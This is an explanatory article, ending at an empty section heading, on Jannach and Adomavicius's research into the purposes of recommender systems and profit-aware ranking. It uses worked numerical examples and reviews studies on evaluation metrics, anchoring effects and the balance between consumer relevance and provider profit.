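# Jannach and Adomavicius on purpose, price and profit in recommender systems

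## Recommender systems before 2016: predicting what people like

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as films or products, for each user. Amazon, Netflix, Spotify and most other large online services run one. For about two decades, academic research on these systems focused mainly on predicting as accurately as possible how much a given person would like a given item.

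Dietmar Jannach and Gediminas Adomavicius think predicting what people like is too narrow an aim. In *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016), they argue that people should judge a recommender system by what it is for, and that its purposes differ for the consumer, who receives the recommendations, and the provider, the firm that runs the system. They also set out a four-level framework that leads from goals to metrics. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017), they look at what happens when a firm lets profit influence the ranking. Their argument matters because a consumer may take a recommendation for advice when it is partly a sales pitch, and the usual accuracy measures do not distinguish between the two.

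In 2017 Jannach, a computer scientist, moved from TU Dortmund in Germany to a full professorship at AAU Klagenfurt in Austria. Adomavicius is a professor of information and decision sciences at the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management.

### Filling the gaps in a table of ratings

The standard picture of a recommender system is a large table. Each row is a person, each column is an item, and each cell holds that person's rating of that item, usually from one to five stars. Where people give no stars, the system can infer a preference from clicks, purchases or time spent. Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody has tried more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The system predicts the missing ratings, a task researchers call matrix completion, and shows each person the items with the highest predictions. Using many people's ratings to make predictions for one person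 is called collaborative filtering.

Matrix factorization is the best-known way to fill the gaps. Suppose a film site has two customers, three films and four ratings:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | ? | ? |

Take 3, the middle of the scale, as the starting guess for every cell. The method gives each person a number and each film a number, and predicts:

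predicted rating = 3 + (person's number × film's number)

The computer searches for numbers that reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. In this example, an exact fit is 1 for Ana, −0.5 for Ben, 2 for film A, −2 for film B and 1 for film C. These numbers give Ana's ratings as 5, 1 and 4, and Ben's rating of film A as 3 − 1 = 2. They also predict Ben's missing ratings, which are 3 + (−0.5 × −2) = 4 for film B and 3 + (−0.5 × 1) = 2.5 for film C. The site therefore shows Ben film B first, even though Ana disliked it, because the ratings so far suggest that his taste is the opposite of hers.

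One rating from Ben is very little evidence. Real systems learn from thousands or millions of ratings and give each person and each item a list of numbers, called latent factors. To make a prediction, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Nobody specifies what the factors stand for. One may track violence or humour, and others may match nothing a viewer could name. Designers usually add a penalty for large numbers, because a model with many factors and few ratings can fit past ratings perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

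### RMSE, NDCG and A/B tests

To test such a method, researchers hide some of the known ratings, predict them from the rest, and compare. The commonest yardstick is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

where n is the number of hidden ratings. Squaring makes one large error cost more than several small ones. Lower is better, and the result is in stars. If Ben later gives film B 3 stars and film C 2, the predictions of 4 and 2.5 were off by 1 and 0.5, and the RMSE is √(1.25 / 2), or about 0.79.

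That figure is realistic. For *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang compared six algorithms on song ratings. The best was item-based collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of a song from their ratings of songs with similar rating patterns. It had an RMSE of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for matrix factorization. Predicting each song's average rating gave 0.89, so on this small dataset the best algorithm removed only about an eighth of the error.

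RMSE can also reward the wrong system. Suppose a rival method had predicted 2.4 stars for film B and 2.6 for film C. Both errors are 0.6, so the rival wins on RMSE, yet it puts the film that Ben likes less at the top. Ranking measures address this problem. One of the most used is NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the true ratings of the items shown, dividing each by a discount that grows down the list:

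DCG = Σ (true rating of the item in position i) / log₂(i + 1)

It then divides the total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The first method puts film B on top and scores 1. The rival's total is 2 + 3/1.585 = 3.89, and the best possible total is 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the rival scores 0.91. A common variant replaces the rating with 2 to the power of the rating, minus 1.

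Both measures use ratings people have already given, whereas an A/B test measures how people respond to a live system. The firm splits its visitors at random between two versions of the system and compares clicks, purchases or subscription renewals. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the system. The few published field tests that Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed in 2017 measured sales, conversion and click-through rates, and some found that accuracy on old ratings was a poor guide to success online. Academics have trouble getting access to such tests because only a firm with customers can run one, and the firm may keep the data private, which makes the result hard for anyone else to check.

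### What the table leaves out

Researchers recognised early on that people use recommendations in different ways. Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues listed several uses in a much-cited 2004 paper on evaluation, and Jannach and Adomavicius summarise five of them. "Annotation in context" means predicting the rating of an item the person is already looking at. "Find good items" means producing a ranked list. "Find all good items" applies when missing a relevant item would have serious consequences, and "recommend sequence" covers cases such as choosing the next track in a playlist. "Just browsing" describes people with no purchase in mind, for whom the interface may matter more than accuracy. These are system tasks, meaning operations for an algorithm to perform, and researchers mostly scored all of them except browsing with the same accuracy measures.

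The Netflix Prize then focused most of the field's effort on reducing root mean squared error (RMSE). In 2006 Netflix released 100 million customer ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team to beat its in-house system's RMSE by 10%. More than 5,000 teams registered, and Netflix paid the prize in 2009. The contest greatly advanced matrix factorization, but it also made it easy to believe that the problem was nearly solved.

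Jannach, Resnick, Tuzhilin and Zanker (2016), in *Recommender Systems: Beyond Matrix Completion*, argue against reducing recommendation to the prediction of hidden ratings. Their first objection is statistical. Predicting hidden ratings is "predicting the past rather than the future", and the ratings people have given differ from those they would give to other items, because people try things they expect to like and tend to rate what they love or hate. In one study they cite, ratings of songs that researchers had assigned at random had a very different distribution from ratings of songs that listeners had picked themselves. An algorithm can therefore predict the hidden ratings well and still do badly on the items it has to recommend.

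The second objection is that RMSE counts every error equally. A site never shows the items it expects people to dislike, so it hardly matters whether one of them deserves one star or three. Ranking measures help with this but still rely on the biased data, and some algorithms optimized for them recommend blockbusters to everyone.

A highly rated item is not always a useful recommendation, an objection that leads toward Jannach and Adomavicius's own argument. Diners may all give a Michelin-starred restaurant five stars, but a traveller on a tight budget will still find the suggestion annoying. Bread and butter are safe predictions in a grocery shop, but recommending them probably sells nothing extra. A second Harry Potter film adds little to a list that already has one. In each case the prediction may be correct, and making it more accurate would not help.

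Jannach, Resnick and colleagues proposed a wider definition of the problem. The system should find a sequence of actions for each user (recommending items, asking questions, explaining a choice) that best serves an overall goal over a chosen period. The goal may come from the user, the provider or both. This is much harder to score than filling gaps in a table, and they offered no standard test for it. They were asking researchers to give up some of the convenience of matrix completion, which had the advantage of public datasets and comparable results.

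### Why the provider's interests matter

Some early recommender systems were stand-alone services with nothing else to sell. Most are now part of a shop, a streaming service or a social network, and make money through that business. Netflix has reported that at least 75% of its downloads and rentals come from its recommender system. When recommendations drive that much demand, a firm has an obvious reason to care which items rank highest. During its DVD years, Netflix filtered its recommendations according to which discs were available. The filter was based on the firm's inventory rather than customers' tastes, though it was arguably good for everyone, as few people want to hear about a film they cannot have.

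Recommendations can serve both the consumer and the provider, because accurate ones bring people back and the provider profits when they return. Jannach and Adomavicius point out in their 2017 paper that the two interests can easily conflict once the system stops suggesting the items with the highest expected value for the consumer and starts to weigh the provider's business goals. The severity of the conflict depends partly on how much recommendations can influence people. If consumers have fixed tastes and ignore bad suggestions, a provider has little to gain by steering them.

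### Experiments on displayed ratings

Psychologists had long known that people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang (2013) tested in the laboratory whether a predicted rating anchors people who have just experienced the item and could go by that experience alone.

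In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it out of five stars. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Those who saw the high prediction before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low one and 3.22 for a control group that saw none. The gap between high and low is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect, though each group had only about 30 people. The prediction had just as much effect when it was shown after the episode, right before the rating, which suggests that it changes how people judge the episode rather than how they experience it. When the researchers described the system as in early development, the averages were 3.08 for the high prediction and 2.83 for the low one, a difference that could be due to chance.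 People apparently treated the prediction as evidence and gave it less weight when the source seemed unreliable.

The second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender system. Each person watched a programme they had not seen before, and the researchers displayed the system's true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or nothing. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, with predictions shifted by anything from −1.5 to +1.5 stars. On average, each star of distortion moved a person's own rating by about 0.35 stars, and the relationship was roughly linear. The correlation between distortion and response averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, so some barely reacted or moved their ratings in the opposite direction.

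These results are a problem for RMSE, because a live system collects ratings from people who have seen its predictions. If the slope from the joke experiment held there, a prediction one star too high would pull the person's rating up by about a third of a star, and the measured error would be about 0.65. The system would look more accurate than it was, and would then train on the distorted rating. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays produce less bias than numerical ones, but no design they tried removed it.

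The same team then ran three more experiments, in which people named the price they would pay for digital songs. The participants were 169 college students in total, according to the researchers' article *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, written for MIT Sloan Management Review and reprinted by The Lowdown Blog (2018). *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes the designs. The first experiment attached random star ratings to songs and presented them as personal predictions. The second used real predictions with deliberate errors added. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before pricing it, which should have given them less reason to rely on the ratings.

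Higher displayed star ratings raised prices in all three experiments, even though the ratings were false. In the paper's appendix, which models the logarithm of price, the coefficients per star are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10, or increases of roughly 18%, 13% and 10%. The university's own summary, *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), put the range at 10 to 15%. The same regressions include the algorithm's actual prediction of how much the person would like the song. This measure of taste had a larger effect than the displayed rating in the second and third experiments, where an extra displayed star moved the price about a quarter as much as an extra predicted star.

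It is uncertain how much of this applies to real shops. A shop usually sets a fixed price, so raising a customer's willingness to pay produces a sale only if they were already willing to pay almost that much. The second television experiment used only programmes with predicted ratings between 2.5 and 3.5 stars, where opinions are probably easiest to sway. The studies also didn't test whether people would come back after overpaying for songs they turned out not to like. And many sites show a ranked list without predicted ratings, so there is no number to act as an anchor.

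A larger experiment casts doubt on whether such signals change what people choose. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, enough money to buy two songs out of ten at €0.99 each. The songs were old American hits that almost none of them knew. Some participants saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some got a recommendation for a second song based on what earlier buyers of their first song chose. None of these had any real effect on which songs sold, although people listened to more songs when they saw what others liked. Position on the screen did matter, and so did a scrolling list that at first showed only the top three songs.

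The two sets of results are compatible. The stars in this study reflected popularity rather than the individual's taste, and participants chose between songs, whereas the earlier experiments measured a price or a rating. Participants also spent nearly 17 minutes on average with just ten songs. Few shoppers would spend that long, and they could not be as thorough with a catalogue of thousands. If the finding about position holds in shops, a provider that wants to steer its customers has less need to inflate star ratings, because it already decides the order of the list.

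## The 2016 framework: from goals to metrics

A provider that controls the order of the list has to decide what that order should achieve. Jannach and Adomavicius observed in 2016 that researchers rarely asked what makes a recommender system good, and the standard answer was a good score on a chosen metric such as RMSE or NDCG. The 2016 framework has four levels, and the metric is chosen last. The table lists them, with the paper's example of a music service.

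| Level | Meaning | Music service |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching goal | The general reason for using or running the system | Raise revenue by making customers more loyal |
| Recommendation purpose | The specific value the system should create, as an effect someone can measure | Get more subscribers to renew each month by keeping them active |
| System task | The operation the algorithm performs | Find artists the listener probably doesn't know but would like |
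| Computational metric | A number for how well the algorithm performs the task | Accuracy, novelty and serendipity, plus monthly subscriptions in an A/B test |

In the last row, novelty measures whether an artist is new to the listener, and serendipity whether the suggestion is a pleasant surprise.

Each step down the table is an assumption. People who discover new artists may not listen more, and people who listen a lot may still cancel. Jannach and Adomavicius therefore want researchers to check, through user studies or live tests, that a metric fits its task and purpose. They cite diversity as a problem case. Researchers often measure it by comparing the genres or other labels of the items in a list, but it is often unclear whether consumers care about the resulting number, or how much accuracy to give up to raise it.

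### Purposes for consumers and providers

For the consumer, the overarching goal is personal utility, such as happiness, satisfaction or knowledge. Jannach and Adomavicius list ten purposes that serve it:

- finding items that match long-term preferences, which is what most research assumes
- notifying people of relevant new items
- showing alternatives to an item
- showing accessories for an item
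- helping people understand the range of options, so that they choose with more confidence
- reminding people of things they already know, such as groceries to reorder
- improving decisions, for instance by offering a few options with explanations
- finding something a group can agree on
- making it easy to browse with no plan to buy
- entertainment

The provider's goal is organizational utility, such as profit, revenue or growth, and it has nine purposes:

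- changing consumers' behaviour, for instance by steering them from bestsellers to niche products or to a more expensive version
- creating extra demand, for instance through accessories
- short-term business success, by promoting items that are in stock or have high margins
- making new and niche items easier to discover
- keeping people on the site longer, which can raise advertising revenue
- building loyalty and trust, and making it costlier to switch to a rival that doesn't know the customer's tastes
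- offering a service that sets the firm apart from competitors
- learning more about customers
- making the site look lively and constantly updated without paying for editorial work

Some of the provider's purposes also serve the consumer. Someone who buys a camera may need a memory card, and the shop earns money by pointing this out. Other purposes can work against the consumer. High switching costs retain unhappy customers as well as happy ones, and pushing people toward the expensive version can be manipulation. Jannach and Adomavicius list these alongside the harmless purposes and don't say which ones a provider should give up.

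### Why the metric can miss both purposes

The framework has separate consumer and provider columns for goals and purposes, but a single set of system tasks and metrics for both. On a film site, for example, the task "find good items" may give the viewer an entertaining evening and the firm more engagement, and a researcher would score both with the same metric, NDCG.

Jannach and Adomavicius conclude that the provider's and the consumer's purposes can conflict, so researchers may need to model and evaluate them separately. For example, more film watching is good for the provider but doesn't necessarily make the viewer more satisfied. A clearer example is a shop that tries to increase profit by using its recommender system to lure consumers to high-margin items that still match their tastes reasonably well. The consumers may think they are seeing the most relevant or most popular items, which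 would be safe choices. They then keep making slightly worse purchases than they could have, and may eventually become dissatisfied.

The other conclusion is that NDCG may reflect neither side's purpose. Ranking items better by predicted preference doesn't guarantee that people will watch more or be more satisfied. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, add that recommending things people would have bought anyway can even reduce a shop's sales, because those recommendations take up space that could have gone to other items.

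To see what researchers measured in practice, Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed the 63 long papers from the previous two years of RecSys, the field's main conference. About 85% used at least one accuracy measure. About 20% tried to improve diversity, novelty or similar qualities, and about another 20% looked at business or domain measures such as click-through rates. These groups overlap, so some of the papers that measured accuracy also looked at other things.

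### What field tests add

*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) added stronger evidence from firms. It reviewed published reports on live systems, along with studies that compared algorithms both on old data and with real users. In most of these studies, the algorithm that was most accurate on old data neither performed best online nor seemed most accurate to users. The paper cites eight such studies and three examples where the offline test did predict the outcome. Netflix never used the winning entry of its own prize, partly because it was unclear whether the gain in accuracy would justify the engineering work.

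The firms used five kinds of business measure: click-through rates, adoption or conversion rates, sales and revenue, changes in which items sell, and user engagement. Where they measured sales directly, the typical gain was between 1% and 5%. A gain of that size is worth a lot of money to a large shop, but it is much smaller than the 200% rise in clicks that YouTube reported when it compared its recommendations with a list of its most-viewed videos.

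Business measures can mislead too. A new algorithm at Google News raised clicks on recommendations by about 30% among fairly active users, but the extra clicks came from other parts of the page, so total clicks did not rise. An online grocer gained only 0.3% in direct revenue from its recommender system, yet sales in one category rose by up to 26% because people discovered products they then bought without clicking on a recommendation. During a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug made the results worse, but it would have looked like a success if judged by queries per person, which rose because people had to search again.

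Jannach and Jugovac also point out that A/B tests often last only weeks, too short to detect a slow loss of customer trust. The algorithm may not be the most important thing to test, either. On one news site, a better algorithm raised click-through rates by 35%, while changing the position and size of the recommendation box raised them by 100%.

Researchers are right to look beyond accuracy, but evaluating recommender systems by their purpose doesn't remove the measurement problem, because clicks can be as poor a proxy for profit as NDCG is for satisfaction.

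### RECO-nomics and the problem of weighing

Even perfect measures of both purposes would not determine how much weight each should get. Jannach and Adomavicius suggest borrowing from economics, where researchers have long studied how to balance the interests of buyers and sellers. They call this RECO-nomics. Their example is allocative efficiency, a measure of social welfare that economists use to judge mechanisms such as auctions. It usually adds up the benefits to buyers and sellers, and the best outcome has the largest total.

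Suppose a shop can recommend one of two items, with benefits in dollars:

| | Consumer | Provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item X | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Item Y | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Y is the better choice by allocative efficiency, although it leaves the consumer $2 worse off than X. The provider gains $3 from Y and could share that gain. With a discount of $2.50 on Y, the consumer would get $5.50 and the provider $1.50, so both would do better than with X. But the total is $7 with or without the discount, so a provider that uses this measure has no reason to offer one. The consumer may believe that Y is the best match and doesn't know that a discount is possible.

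RECO-nomics was a sensible proposal for research, but Jannach and Adomavicius offer no rule for when a provider may recommend Y in such cases. They write that the shop with high-margin items may need "a delicate balance" between profit and accuracy, and they admit that economic models rest on simplifying assumptions.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller reply. It covers multistakeholder evaluation, which judges a system by its effects on several groups. For a music service, these include songwriters, artists, labels and concert venues as well as listeners and the firm. Evaluators should identify the groups, ask them what they value, turn the answers into metrics and let the groups check that the metrics make sense. For an artist who wants a larger audience, for example, the metric could be the number of people outside their regular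 audience who were recommended one of their songs and played it to the end, divided by the size of the regular audience.

If someone then needs a single verdict, Burke and colleagues describe several ways to reach one. They compare whole systems, but X and Y can stand for two versions of a system:

- **Weights.** If the consumer's benefit has weight w and the provider's has 1 − w, X scores 1 + 4w and Y scores 4 − w. X wins if w is above 0.6.
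- **Constraints.** If the consumer must get at least 4, only X qualifies, however much the provider would earn from Y.
- **The Pareto frontier.** This is the set of options where nobody can gain without someone else losing. It rules out an item worth 2 to the consumer and 3 to the provider, because Y is better for both. X and Y are both on the frontier, so it can't choose between them.
- **Expert judgments.** Experts say which of two sets of scores is better overall, and a machine-learning model infers a general rule from their answers.

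With each of these methods, someone still has to make a value judgment when picking the weight, the minimum or the experts. Burke and colleagues want the affected groups to take part in such decisions, and they warn that a good average can hide bad results for some people. They leave who has the final say to future research, but note that in a company the answer is often very concrete.

Consumers seldom learn how a firm weighs their interests against others. Burke and colleagues say that platforms are often reluctant to discuss interests other than the consumer's, and use labels such as "Recommended for you". They found a rare exception at the bottom of a Spotify page, where the company discloses that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations.

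### Research practice since 2016

Academic practice has changed much less than the arguments about it. Jannach and Bauer found that over 92% of 117 recommender systems papers from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019 relied only on offline experiments, meaning tests on old data. At RecSys, the share was almost three in four. They call this a McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who is said to have relied too much on easily collected numbers during the Vietnam War. When asked why they continued to work this way, colleagues typically told them that they would need a real system or that user studies are difficult.

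Specialists in evaluation have similar habits. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) reviewed 57 papers on evaluation from 2017 to 2022 and found mostly offline experiments that used a few accuracy metrics and gave little attention to other qualities. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of systems that try to reflect the full mix of a person's interests, found that 88% of the studies were offline and only one paper reported an online experiment. These counts use different samples and definitions, so they can't show a trend, but none of them suggests that the field has moved away from offline accuracy.

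Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, conclude that "standard practice has changed little". NDCG, precision and recall have replaced RMSE, but researchers still optimize for old data. Said and colleagues add that reviewers sometimes object to research on people because it doesn't improve an algorithm. Offline tests are still worth keeping because they are cheap and other researchers can repeat them. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked whether the usual tests on sparse data rank algorithms in the same order as tests with much fuller user feedback. The agreement depended on the dataset and the kind of feedback, and no test design was best in every case.

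More has changed outside the field's mainstream. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) identified 135 papers on what they call economic recommender systems, which use prices, profits and ideas from marketing to make an organisation more profitable. Firms also routinely test business measures. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, Zou and Sun (2025) collected 228 papers from 2020 to 2024 that had at least one industry author and an A/B test. According to them, academics judge a model by precision, recall or NDCG, while firms judge it by revenue, engagement and efficiency.

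Jannach returned to this split with Li Chen in *Recommender Systems in Industry* (2026). According to *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* (2026), an overview of new journal articles, Jannach and Chen survey uses from shopping to health and find that the purpose of a recommendation varies with the setting and the provider's business model. They want researchers to evaluate an algorithm as part of a working service, because a small gain in ranking may not justify slower responses or more maintenance. They also call for closer cooperation between universities and firms.

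That cooperation matters especially for research on profit, because public datasets rarely contain business information. When Jannach and Adomavicius studied profitable recommendations in 2017, they had to make up the profit figures.

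## The 2017 study: ranking by relevance and profit

Jannach and Adomavicius used those figures in a small simulation. In the rest of their 2017 workshop paper, they survey earlier research on price-aware and profit-aware systems. Price-aware systems use information about what items cost or how much a person likes to spend, while profit-aware systems use information about how much the provider earns on each item. If a shop knows that someone usually spends about €40 on shoes, it can show them shoes they are more likely to want, but the shop's margin on a pair gives them no reason to want it.

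### Price awareness, discounts and personalised prices

One example in the survey is Jannach and Ludewig (2017), *Determining Characteristics of Successful Recommendations from Log Data*, which analysed logs of which items the fashion retailer Zalando recommended and which of them people bought. When a recommended item was in the same price band as the item the shopper had just viewed, the conversion rate from recommendation to purchase was 3.62%, compared with 1.40% when it was in a different band. Matching the brand made a bigger difference, with a rate of 4.23% for the same brand and 0.95% for a different one.

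This was not a randomised test, and items in the same price band often share a brand or category, so price alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But experiments on old data also suggest that price matters. Ge and colleagues predicted interest in package tours more accurately when they added the cost of each tour to matrix factorization.

Price data also helps when someone shops in a category for the first time. In *Economic Recommender Systems*, De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) describe experiments by Chen and colleagues in which standard algorithms performed 40% worse in such categories, while adding price preferences improved performance by 43% over the best existing methods. They also describe a system that became more accurate on average after its designers added prices. That gain could come from predicting cheap items better and expensive ones worse, so a change that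 improves recommendations for most consumers can still lose the firm money.

A shop can also change an item's price. At Zalando, the conversion rate was 8.12% for discounted recommendations and 0.45% for other recommendations, so shoppers did not seem to dismiss the discounted ones as advertising. But items with larger discounts also tended to be popular that day, and it's impossible to tell from the logs how many people would have bought them at full price.

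A shop that can estimate how much someone is willing to pay can personalise its prices, lowering them to win a sale or raising them to earn more from a sale it would have made anyway. Zhao and colleagues used a lottery to get 79 people to reveal what they would pay for some products, then predicted what they would pay for others. Personal promotions earned more than three times the profit of Amazon's prices, but the researchers didn't know the products' costs and had to invent the profit data. Jannach and Adomavicius point out that the effect of such pricing on long-term customer satisfaction was unknown.

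### The MovieLens simulation

To illustrate the trade-off between relevance and profit, Jannach and Adomavicius used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings. They gave each film a random profit, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of $2, a minimum of $0 and a maximum of $4. They used matrix factorization to predict how each user would rate each film. They then re-ranked the films for each user, discarding those below a relevance threshold and filling the top-10 list with the most profitable films that remained.

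They first assumed that every user buys one film from the list. Without re-ranking, the average profit was about $2, as expected with random profits. A threshold of around 4.5 stars raised it by about 50%, to $3, with a minimal loss of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 4 raised profit by more than 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

Assuming that every user buys a film overstates profit, because a shop could then recommend terrible films and still sell one to everybody. Jannach and Adomavicius therefore repeated the exercise with a purchase probability that falls exponentially as the predicted rating falls. Profit now peaked at a threshold of 4.5. Below that, the wider choice of profitable films no longer made up for lost sales. Without re-ranking, the average profit was $1.30, which implies that about 65% of users bought something. Every re-ranked version they reported earned more.

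An example with three invented films shows why there is a peak. Suppose the shop can recommend only one film, and the probability that a customer buys it is exp(−2 × (5 − rating)).

| Film | Predicted rating | Profit if sold | Probability of purchase | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | $1 | 67% | $0.67 |
| B | 4.6 | $3 | 45% | $1.35 |
| C | 4.2 | $4 | 20% | $0.81 |

With a threshold of 4.7, only A qualifies. With 4.5, A and B qualify, and the shop picks B, which has the higher profit. With 4.0, the shop picks C and earns less, because four out of five people don't buy it. The best of the three thresholds is 4.5.

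### How far to trust the result

The best threshold depends heavily on the purchase curve. If the 2 in the formula were 0.5, people would care much less about relevance, and C would be the best choice, with an expected profit of $2.68. If it were 6, they would be so choosy that A would be the best choice, at $0.30. Jannach and Adomavicius assumed a simple curve, so a real shop has no particular reason to set its threshold at 4.5.

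The results also depend on the profits being random. A film's profit was unrelated to how much people liked it, so lowering the threshold always added more films with profits near $4. In a shop where the most relevant items already have high margins, re-ranking would add little profit. If popular items have low margins, which De Biasio and colleagues say is sometimes the case, the shop would have to give up more relevance for each extra dollar.

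The simulation also treated predicted ratings as correct. But even the best algorithm in the song-rating comparison had an RMSE almost four times the rating gap between films A and B, so a film whose predicted rating passes a threshold of 4.5 can still disappoint the person who buys it.

The simulation also had no repeat customers, so a disappointing purchase could not lose the firm a later sale. It had no prices either. In a real shop, an item may be more profitable because it costs more, in which case the consumer pays more for a less relevant item.

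Jannach and Adomavicius acknowledge that the profit data was synthetic and their assumptions about purchases "highly stylized", but they still call the results "strong indicators of the economic potential" of considering profit. That is reasonable if it means that a firm can usually earn more by using profit to choose among items of similar relevance. But the size of the gain can't be estimated from synthetic profit data.

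### Other ways to combine relevance and profit

A threshold is a crude tool because it treats an item just above the line as if it were as good as a perfect match. An older alternative is to rank items by expected profit:

score = probability of purchase × profit

This formula picks film B without any threshold. Chen and colleagues tested it in 2008 on synthetic grocery transactions and raised profit without losing much accuracy. In their review, De Biasio and colleagues write the 2017 method as this formula plus a threshold, which differs from the 2017 paper's description. With a threshold of 4.0, their version would pick B, whereas ranking by profit alone picks C.

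Another option is a weighted sum:

score = w × relevance + (1 − w) × profit

With the ratings and dollar profits above and w = 0.9, the scores are 4.42 for A, 4.44 for B and 4.18 for C, so B narrowly ranks first. With w = 0.5, they are 2.90, 3.80 and 4.10, so C ranks first. The effect of the weight depends on the units. If the shop measured profit in cents, C would rank first even at w = 0.9, so designers usually put relevance and profit on a common scale first. Some methods also set limits, such as a maximum price for each consumer or a maximum number of sponsored items in each list.

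Kompan, Gaspar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Customer Price Preference and Product Profit Role in Recommender Systems*, combined price awareness with profit awareness. They multiplied each item's predicted relevance by

(1 + log₁₀(0.1 + 0.9 × price / cost))^α + (1 + log₁₀(0.1 + 0.9 × price / usual price))^β

where the usual price is the average price of the customer's past purchases. A positive α favours high-margin items, and a negative β favours items cheaper than the customer usually buys. The logarithm keeps profit from swamping relevance. For an item that sells for twice its cost, the first bracket is only 1.28.

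They tested this on data from two fashion shops with real profit figures. At the larger shop, precision, the share of recommended items that people bought, rose by 24%, and the profit measure rose by 27%. At the other shop, which served low-income customers, the gains were 3% and 4%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers reported results for the most precise of 441 combinations of α and β, which they apparently chose using the same data as the test. Still, favouring low-margin items made recommendations less accurate at both shops, so profit and relevance were not independent, which is a useful correction to the 2017 simulation.

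All these scores count the full profit on an item, even if the customer would have bought it anyway or buys it instead of something else. Bodapati argued in 2008 that a firm should compare what a customer is likely to do with and without the recommendation. Heng (2026), in *StoBasket*, applies similar accounting to a shopping basket. If regular burger patties earn $1.50 and premium ones $3.00, persuading someone to switch earns the shop only $1.50 more. Adding cheddar earns its full margin of $1.20. The method also allows for interactions between recommendations, since a person who accepts the premium patties may be more likely to add the cheddar.

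Heng, who works for the retail technology company Tote AI, ran simulations calibrated on five public basket datasets. On three of them, a standard recommender re-ranked by margin missed between 11% and 52% of the extra margin that the best possible offers would have earned. On baskets from the grocery service Instacart, the best possible offers would have earned about $0.47 of extra margin per basket. The accounting improves on the 2017 method, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the customers were simulated.

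### Building profit into training

Re-ranking starts from a model that knows nothing about profit. De Biasio, Jannach and Navarin (2024), in *Model-based approaches to profit-aware recommendation*, instead changed the loss function, the measure of error that a model learns to reduce. For data on purchases, a common loss is

−Σ [x × ln(p) + (1 − x) × ln(1 − p)]

where x is 1 if the person bought the item and 0 if not, and p is the model's score between 0 and 1. The profit-aware version multiplies the first term by the item's profit. If the model gives a score of 0.5 to a film that someone bought, the ordinary penalty is 0.69. For a film that earns $3, the new penalty is 2.08. The model therefore tries harder to get profitable purchases right, and the firm doesn't need to re-rank anything later.

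De Biasio and colleagues applied this loss to matrix factorization and to a neural network. They also adapted Bayesian personalized ranking, which learns to score items a person bought above items they did not. Their version weights each comparison by the profit on the purchased item.

They used three datasets. For Amazon's tools and home improvement category, they assumed that profit was 20% of the price. For Yelp restaurants, they used the number of dollar signs in the price category, from 1 to 4, as the profit. Only Foodmart, a sample supermarket database from Microsoft, included costs from which they could calculate profit. They measured relevance by NDCG, and value by a version of NDCG that weights each purchased item by its profit. The changes for ten recommendations, calculated from the paper's averages, were:

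| Dataset | Matrix factorization: value | Matrix factorization: relevance | Bayesian ranking: value | Bayesian ranking: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +45% | +1% | +26% | −5% |
| Foodmart | +74% | +4% | +31% | −21% |
| Yelp | +11% | +7% | +1% | −3% |

Value rose in every case. De Biasio and colleagues write that relevance almost always fell in return, but it rose slightly with matrix factorization on all three datasets. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between the three random splits of the data.

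The comparison with re-ranking was mixed. On Amazon, re-ranking the Bayesian model's results by score times profit reduced value by 87%. A few Amazon items were so profitable that they could rank first with a tiny score. For example, an item with a score of 0.03 and a profit of $200 ranks above one with a score of 0.8 and a profit of $5. On Foodmart, the same re-ranking raised value by 59% and reduced relevance by only 12%, which is better on both counts than changing the loss. The strongest argument for the new loss may be speed. On Amazon, the Bayesian model took about 5 seconds to make its predictions with either loss, and about 30 seconds with this re-ranking.

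These experiments score recommendations against purchases people really made, so they don't assume a guaranteed purchase as the first MovieLens simulation did. But they also can't detect a purchase that a new recommendation would have caused.

### The 2023 review and recent live tests

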